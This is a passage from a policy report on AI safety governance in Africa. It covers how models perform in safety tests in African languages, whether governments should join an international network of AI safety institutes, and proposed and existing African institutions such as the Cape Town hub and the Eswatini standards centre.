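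Poor comprehension can also make a model look less safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that several older models refused far less often in Yoruba than in English, sometimes because they hadn't understood the request. One model understood Yoruba well and remained fairly safe. A tester who only counted refusals would rate the Hausa model as perfectly safe and some of the models tested in Yoruba as completely unsafe, when both results partly reflect poor comprehension.

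The Network's own work revealed similar weaknesses. Vij and colleagues found that models answering in Kiswahili sometimes gave a warning but still provided part of the harmful instructions.

The UN's scientists similarly found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text to train on than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. They give the example of a scam in East Africa, which might use mobile money and a local language. A filter designed for English messages and bank transfers could easily miss it.

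When the findings came out, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI could leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind", according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

All this shows that African languages need testing, but governments don't have to join the Network for that testing to happen. Most of the researchers behind *AfriGuard* belong to Masakhane, a community that works on African languages, and the project had money from the Lacuna Fund and Google.org. The researchers also trained a small filter that performed competitively with much larger ones. A Network member might add a working relationship with developers, who could then fix a problem before a model's release.

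### What would joining cost?

Staying away from the summits has few legal consequences because their declarations are non-binding. But a government that stays away can miss later opportunities, such as the seats on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel that Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda gained through the Bletchley Park summit.

Joining the Network is a bigger step. The mission statement sets no admission procedure, so a government would first have to find out how to join.

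Joining would mainly require suitable staff. Kenya's team in the joint exercises seems to have had four people. For *AfriGuard*, Azime and colleagues used three native speakers and a coordinator per language to sort requests by type of harm. A ministry with four suitable people could therefore assign them either to the Network's tests or to a public dataset in a language the Network has never covered. The comparison isn't exact, since *AfriGuard* also needed a large research team and powerful processors.

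A government can also use the Network's public guidance and test prompts without joining. The UN offers another route, because its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes for all member states. The Panel's next annual report will inform the next Global Dialogue, which is scheduled for May 2027 according to the UN's page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*. African governments outside the Network are not alone, since the Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

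#### A seat without a laboratory

A more political objection is that a country that cannot test models may lend its name to an agenda that others have set. The richer members can present the Network as global because Kenya belongs to it, even if they choose the models, the computers and most of the questions. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* includes a related warning that powerful states' focus on technical safety could lead global bodies to overlook AI's social and economic effects, to which Africa is especially vulnerable.

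Orembo comes close to making this objection when she writes that Africa "does not simply need a seat at existing safety tables" and calls for institutions that can produce evidence from African settings. But she doesn't tell governments to stay out, and she sees Kenya's membership as an encouraging first step that needs to be supported by technical capacity.

Other writers want more than attendance. Okolo and Raji (2026) call for a redistribution of resources as well as meaningful participation. Chinasa Okolo also co-wrote the article urging Africans to engage with the Network. Tombe and Kilungu argue in *Priorities for Africa* that global governance is not enough by itself and that Africa needs stronger national and regional responses.

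Waiting for a laboratory before joining would also be a mistake. *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion article in Rwanda's New Times, points out that AI tools already influence decisions in schools, hospitals and banks across the Global South. Kenya's experience suggests that states don't need a laboratory to take part, since its team contributed to two joint exercises without one.

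Whether joining the Network is worth the staff time therefore depends on the country. Nigeria has a national AI centre and speakers of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, three of the languages in *AfriGuard*, so it could offer the Network knowledge that current members probably lack. Seychelles has a much smaller civil service and would probably gain more by having one official read the published guidance and use it when the government buys an AI system.

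## What African institutions for AI safety are proposed or being built?

Researchers have proposed a continental AI safety institute, a regional task force and a yearly African Union forum, but none comes with a budget. Existing organisations are more modest and include a research hub at the University of Cape Town and a standards centre that opened in Eswatini in October 2026. A regional body could probably join the Network, as the European Union has done, but it would first need a mandate from African governments.

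### An institute, language tests and a forum

The most detailed plan is in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which 25 researchers and practitioners published in August 2025. They propose an African AI Safety Institute that would test AI models made in Africa, study risks in the region and develop policies to reduce them. The institute would also set up local teams for particular problems, such as misinformation, and represent African priorities abroad.

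Testing African models should be fairly easy to arrange, since a small developer in Accra, for example, may well welcome the help. But the most capable models come from other continents. Segun and his co-authors want the institute to evaluate those too, and recommend that it secure advanced computing power. With enough of it, the institute could run downloadable models on its own machines. It would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and Segun and his co-authors don't explain how it would get that permission.

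They look to companies and non-profit organisations for funding but don't name any. If AI developers were among the funders, the institute would depend on companies whose products it was supposed to judge.

The same plan calls for tests in more than 25 African languages, mainly to measure how accurately and fairly a proposed early warning system would work in each one. The system would scan social media, messaging services and radio for deepfakes and organised disinformation. It might, for example, flag a message inciting violence in Oromo before many people had seen it. The project would publish its datasets, so researchers could perhaps reuse some of the material for the kind of chatbot tests that safety institutes run.

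A system that monitors messages in 25 languages could also help a government watch its critics. Elsewhere in the paper, Segun and his co-authors describe activists' fears about facial recognition in Zimbabwe and Uganda, and the Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter to delete posts. They want journalists and community groups to receive the warnings, but they don't say who would run the system or which messages it could read, and the risk of surveillance depends on both.

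The African Union Commission would lead the proposed yearly forum, which would include all 55 member states and have a first mandate of at least ten years. Unlike the yearly conference proposed in the African Union's AI strategy, the forum would also publish an annual report on risks and incidents, draft model regulations and work with organisations such as Interpol on cybercrime.

Segun and his co-authors also want African states to use the forum to negotiate jointly with technology companies for fair terms and better safeguards. This may be the most valuable part of the plan, because a company can refuse Gambia early access to a model more easily than it can refuse 55 governments. AI companies promised in New Delhi to strengthen their testing in under-represented languages, so the forum could begin with a smaller request for the results in Hausa or Amharic.

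### A task force or an African Union institute

In May 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues proposed a quicker start. They wanted the Africa AI Council to convene a temporary working group of experts already active on the continent. The group would advise the Council, agree on a regional position and help establish a permanent task force on AI safety and security.

The task force would check that AI models in use in Africa met its safety standards. It would also study how AI risks appear in particular countries, because governments have too little research on this to guide their policies. Models in use are easier to test than unreleased ones, since a tester can often query them like any other customer. But people may already rely on a model by the time the task force finds a problem.

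The main argument for this approach is speed. Wiaterek and colleagues note that recommended timelines for building national AI governance run 12 to 24 months or more, and they think AI is advancing too fast to wait for every country to finish that process. A shared team could start sooner and cost less. As countries built their own units, the task force would gradually become a place for them to exchange methods. The proposal leaves open who would host and fund the task force and how independent it would be.

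In July 2026 Orembo proposed a regional safety institute that would operate through the African Union. She argues that African countries differ greatly in capacity and that few could build a sophisticated testing body of their own. A regional institute would pool scarce experts and build on the African Union's existing data policy framework and AI strategy. She wants civil society groups to be "integral" to it because they often see harm from AI long before it appears in official reports.

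| Proposal | Main work | Who would run it | Who would pay | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African AI Safety Institute (*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*) | Test African models, study regional risks, develop policy | Not specified | Companies and non-profits, none named | Would seek computing power to test frontier models; no plan for unreleased ones |
| Early warning system with tests in 25+ languages (same paper) | Detect deepfakes and organised disinformation | Not specified | Companies and non-profits, none named | Not addressed |
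| Annual forum (same paper) | Report on risks, draft model rules, negotiate with companies | African Union Commission | Companies and non-profits, none named | Could negotiate for it jointly |
| Working group (Wiaterek and colleagues) | Agree on a regional position, advise the Council | Africa AI Council | Not specified | Not needed for most of its work |
| Permanent task force (Wiaterek and colleagues) | Check models in use, carry out research for governments | Host not chosen | Not specified | Not addressed |
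| Regional institute (Orembo) | Produce safety evidence from African settings | African Union | Not specified | Not addressed |

These proposals and their supporters overlap a good deal. Joanna Wiaterek and Cecil Abungu, who wrote the task force proposal with Chinasa Okolo, are also among Segun's co-authors. The main disagreement is over the host. The African Union has more authority to speak for governments but has been slow to agree on a common AI position. The Africa AI Council might move faster, but its expected reluctance to regulate could be awkward for a task force that finds a popular product unsafe.

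Any of these bodies would also need regulators to act on its findings. Some of the necessary laws are in place. Segun and his co-authors report that 36 of the continent's 54 countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Enforcement is weaker, as they acknowledge, so a regional institute might have to train regulators as well as test models.

### The hub in Cape Town

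In a plan published in August 2025, Segun and his co-authors wrote that Africa had no dedicated research and policy centre on AI safety. Such a centre, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, launched on 28 September (Julius 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The University of Cape Town hosts the hub and leads it jointly with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation.

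The timing is unsurprising because the same people were involved in the proposal and the hub. Segun and six of his co-authors listed the Global Center as their affiliation, and another co-author, Jonathan Shock, is interim director of the university's AI initiative. The hub could therefore be an early version of the institute they proposed, though its role is narrower.

The hub's money comes from abroad through AI for Development, a programme funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes the hub as the programme's twelfth lab in sub-Saharan Africa. It is the first of the labs to focus on policy and governance.

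The hub has a three-year plan to conduct research, provide training and influence policy, according to ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025). Its researchers intend to study the effects of advanced AI and test ways to reduce the risks. Their partners include Masakhane, the community that did much of the work on *AfriGuard*. By August 2026 the UCT AI Initiative had also invited applications for a master's fellowship in AI governance and "harm mapping".

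Testing frontier models takes computing power, and the university expects to have more. iAfrica's *University of Cape Town to Build Africa's Largest AI-Dedicated GPU Compute Cluster* describes the African Compute Initiative, which is part of the same £58 million British and Canadian programme. The university planned to have the cluster running within a year of the announcement. It would serve about 100 active users in the first year and 300 within three years, at five or more institutions.

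The planned uses include climate modelling, health forecasting, work on African languages and astronomy, but not safety testing. However, researchers will be able to run and adapt AI models on the cluster, and safety-testing a downloadable model requires the same equipment. The hub's researchers would have to compete with astronomers for time on the cluster.

### Other research groups

Wiaterek and colleagues write that a regional task force could build on Action Lab Africa, the ILINA Program and the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. In September 2024, ILINA published an article by Grace Chege asking whether the African Union's new AI strategy contained concrete safety proposals or "high-tech hype". Segun and his co-authors cite Chege when they criticise the strategy for putting little emphasis on technical safety measures.

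Researchers launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which spans several continents, at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, opened the session and argued that organisations from the Global South remain under-represented although AI is spreading quickly through critical sectors there. The group is separate from the similarly named Network of government testing bodies, and membership in one gives no standing in the other.

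### The standards centre in Eswatini

On 27 October 2026, the Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, the authority provides leadership, knowledge of standards and national coordination, while AICE Africa provides expertise in AI governance, technical work and training.

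The centre has official standing in Eswatini because the Standards Authority is a public body. The International Trade Administration's *Eswatini Country Commercial Guide* describes the authority as a state-owned organisation under the commerce ministry, which the government created under a 2003 law. That standing is limited to Eswatini. The partners say they want to build Africa's capacity to assess AI, but allAfrica reports no mandate from the African Union or any other government. Eswatini has not signed any of the summit texts.

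Eswatini's standards centre is a smaller project than the headline of Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* suggests. The centre's first task is to reform the Standards Authority's own operations. AICE Africa and the authority are developing an AI platform to handle information about standards, certification and inspections. After that, they plan to train auditors and regulators and offer services to industry.

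A proposed laboratory is the part most like a safety institute. It would test AI systems, taking into account African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions. The partners also hope to certify AI systems, but only once they have reliable methods, qualified staff and accreditation. This caution is sensible because a certificate based on a poor test could lead a hospital to trust an unsafe product.

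The centre plans to use the international standards ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 might check that a bank has put somebody in charge of its lending system and keeps a record of known problems. This could reduce deployment risk, but it wouldn't reveal whether the model behind the system could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

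### National plans outside Kenya

Kenya's draft AI policy proposes a national safety institute. South Africa has more universities and computing power. In 2024 its government published a policy framework with a provisional section on safety and security, which called for stronger cybersecurity and ways to identify AI risks. But in April 2026 it withdrew a draft national policy from public consultation after readers found AI-generated references in it, according to iAfrica's *Western Cape AI Cluster Launches as Province Moves Ahead on AI Ecosystem*.

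The withdrawal left South Africa without a formal national framework, and so without a policy to give its safety hub, the best known in Africa, an official role. In August, *Cape Town to host Activate SA Summit* (Patel, 2026) still described the policy as undergoing a "reset". The Western Cape province had meanwhile started its own three-year AI programme with an industry association, mainly to attract investment and create jobs.

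According to Segun and his co-authors, Ghana, Morocco and Rwanda had addressed AI safety in policy by August 2025, but not through dedicated institutes. Ghana was working on a framework to keep AI safe and reliable. Morocco's National Human Rights Council had called for "human rights by design", meaning that developers should build protections into a system from the start. Rwanda's national policy suggested guidelines for buying trustworthy AI. Any of these governments may have gone further since.

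Nigeria already has a National Center for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which would be an obvious place for a testing team if the government wanted one.

Namibia opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026. iAfrica's *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* reports that it has centres for datasets, research, software and innovation, each meant to fix a weakness that the country found in a 2025 assessment. None is for safety, but the datasets centre could help testers because AI training data contains almost no Oshiwambo, Otjiherero or other Namibian languages. The government has not published a budget or staff numbers for the institute.

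Mozambique's draft strategy instead provides for regulatory sandboxes like Kenya's, which can help with deployment risk but not with testing frontier models. The Independent's *Mozambique moves to govern AI as more African states build laws* reports that the government finished its public consultation in June 2026 and set up a national AI commission to review the final draft.

### Could a regional body join the Network?

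The European Union and France are both members of the network, so a regional body can belong alongside one of its own states. Kenya would therefore not need to give up its place for an African body to join.

Under the Network's mission statement, an African body would have to show that governments had authorised it and that its work included safety and evaluation. It wouldn't need a laboratory or the power to regulate companies.

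Orembo's institute would fit this description best. The African Union's heads of state or its Executive Council could create it by a decision, and a treaty would be needed only if governments wanted the institute to have powers over companies. The Union's AI strategy already recommends a centre of excellence on AI safety and security.

A task force under the Africa AI Council would have a weaker claim to represent African states. Fifty-two states backed the Council at Kigali, but Smart Africa, which oversees it, also has private partners. A government mandate for the Council also wouldn't automatically cover a new task force. The Cape Town hub would need a government to designate it, because a university lab with foreign grants doesn't represent any state. The Eswatini centre is closer to a government office, but it would represent only Eswatini.

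An African Union institute would lack the legal powers that the AI Act gives the European Union's AI Office. This wouldn't disqualify it from the network of AI safety institutes, which Kenya joined without such powers, but the institute would have to rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

The politics of joining the Network may be harder than meeting its written terms. The Network hasn't admitted any new members since its launch, and its current members now concentrate on measurement, so they would probably ask what a newcomer could contribute. An African body could offer people able to write and judge tests in languages that no current member covers. Before applying, it might publish a few good tests of its own, which it could do with downloadable models and without anyone's permission.

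Working through Kenya would be quicker than waiting for the African Union to decide who should represent it. Segun and his co-authors already want to build on Kenya's involvement, and its small team would benefit from help. Researchers in Nigeria could, for example, write tasks in Hausa and Yoruba for Kenya to propose for the next joint testing exercise. Kenya would have to be willing to share its role, and the other members would have to agree. The Nigerian researchers would still have no seat of their own, but their languages could be included in the tests.
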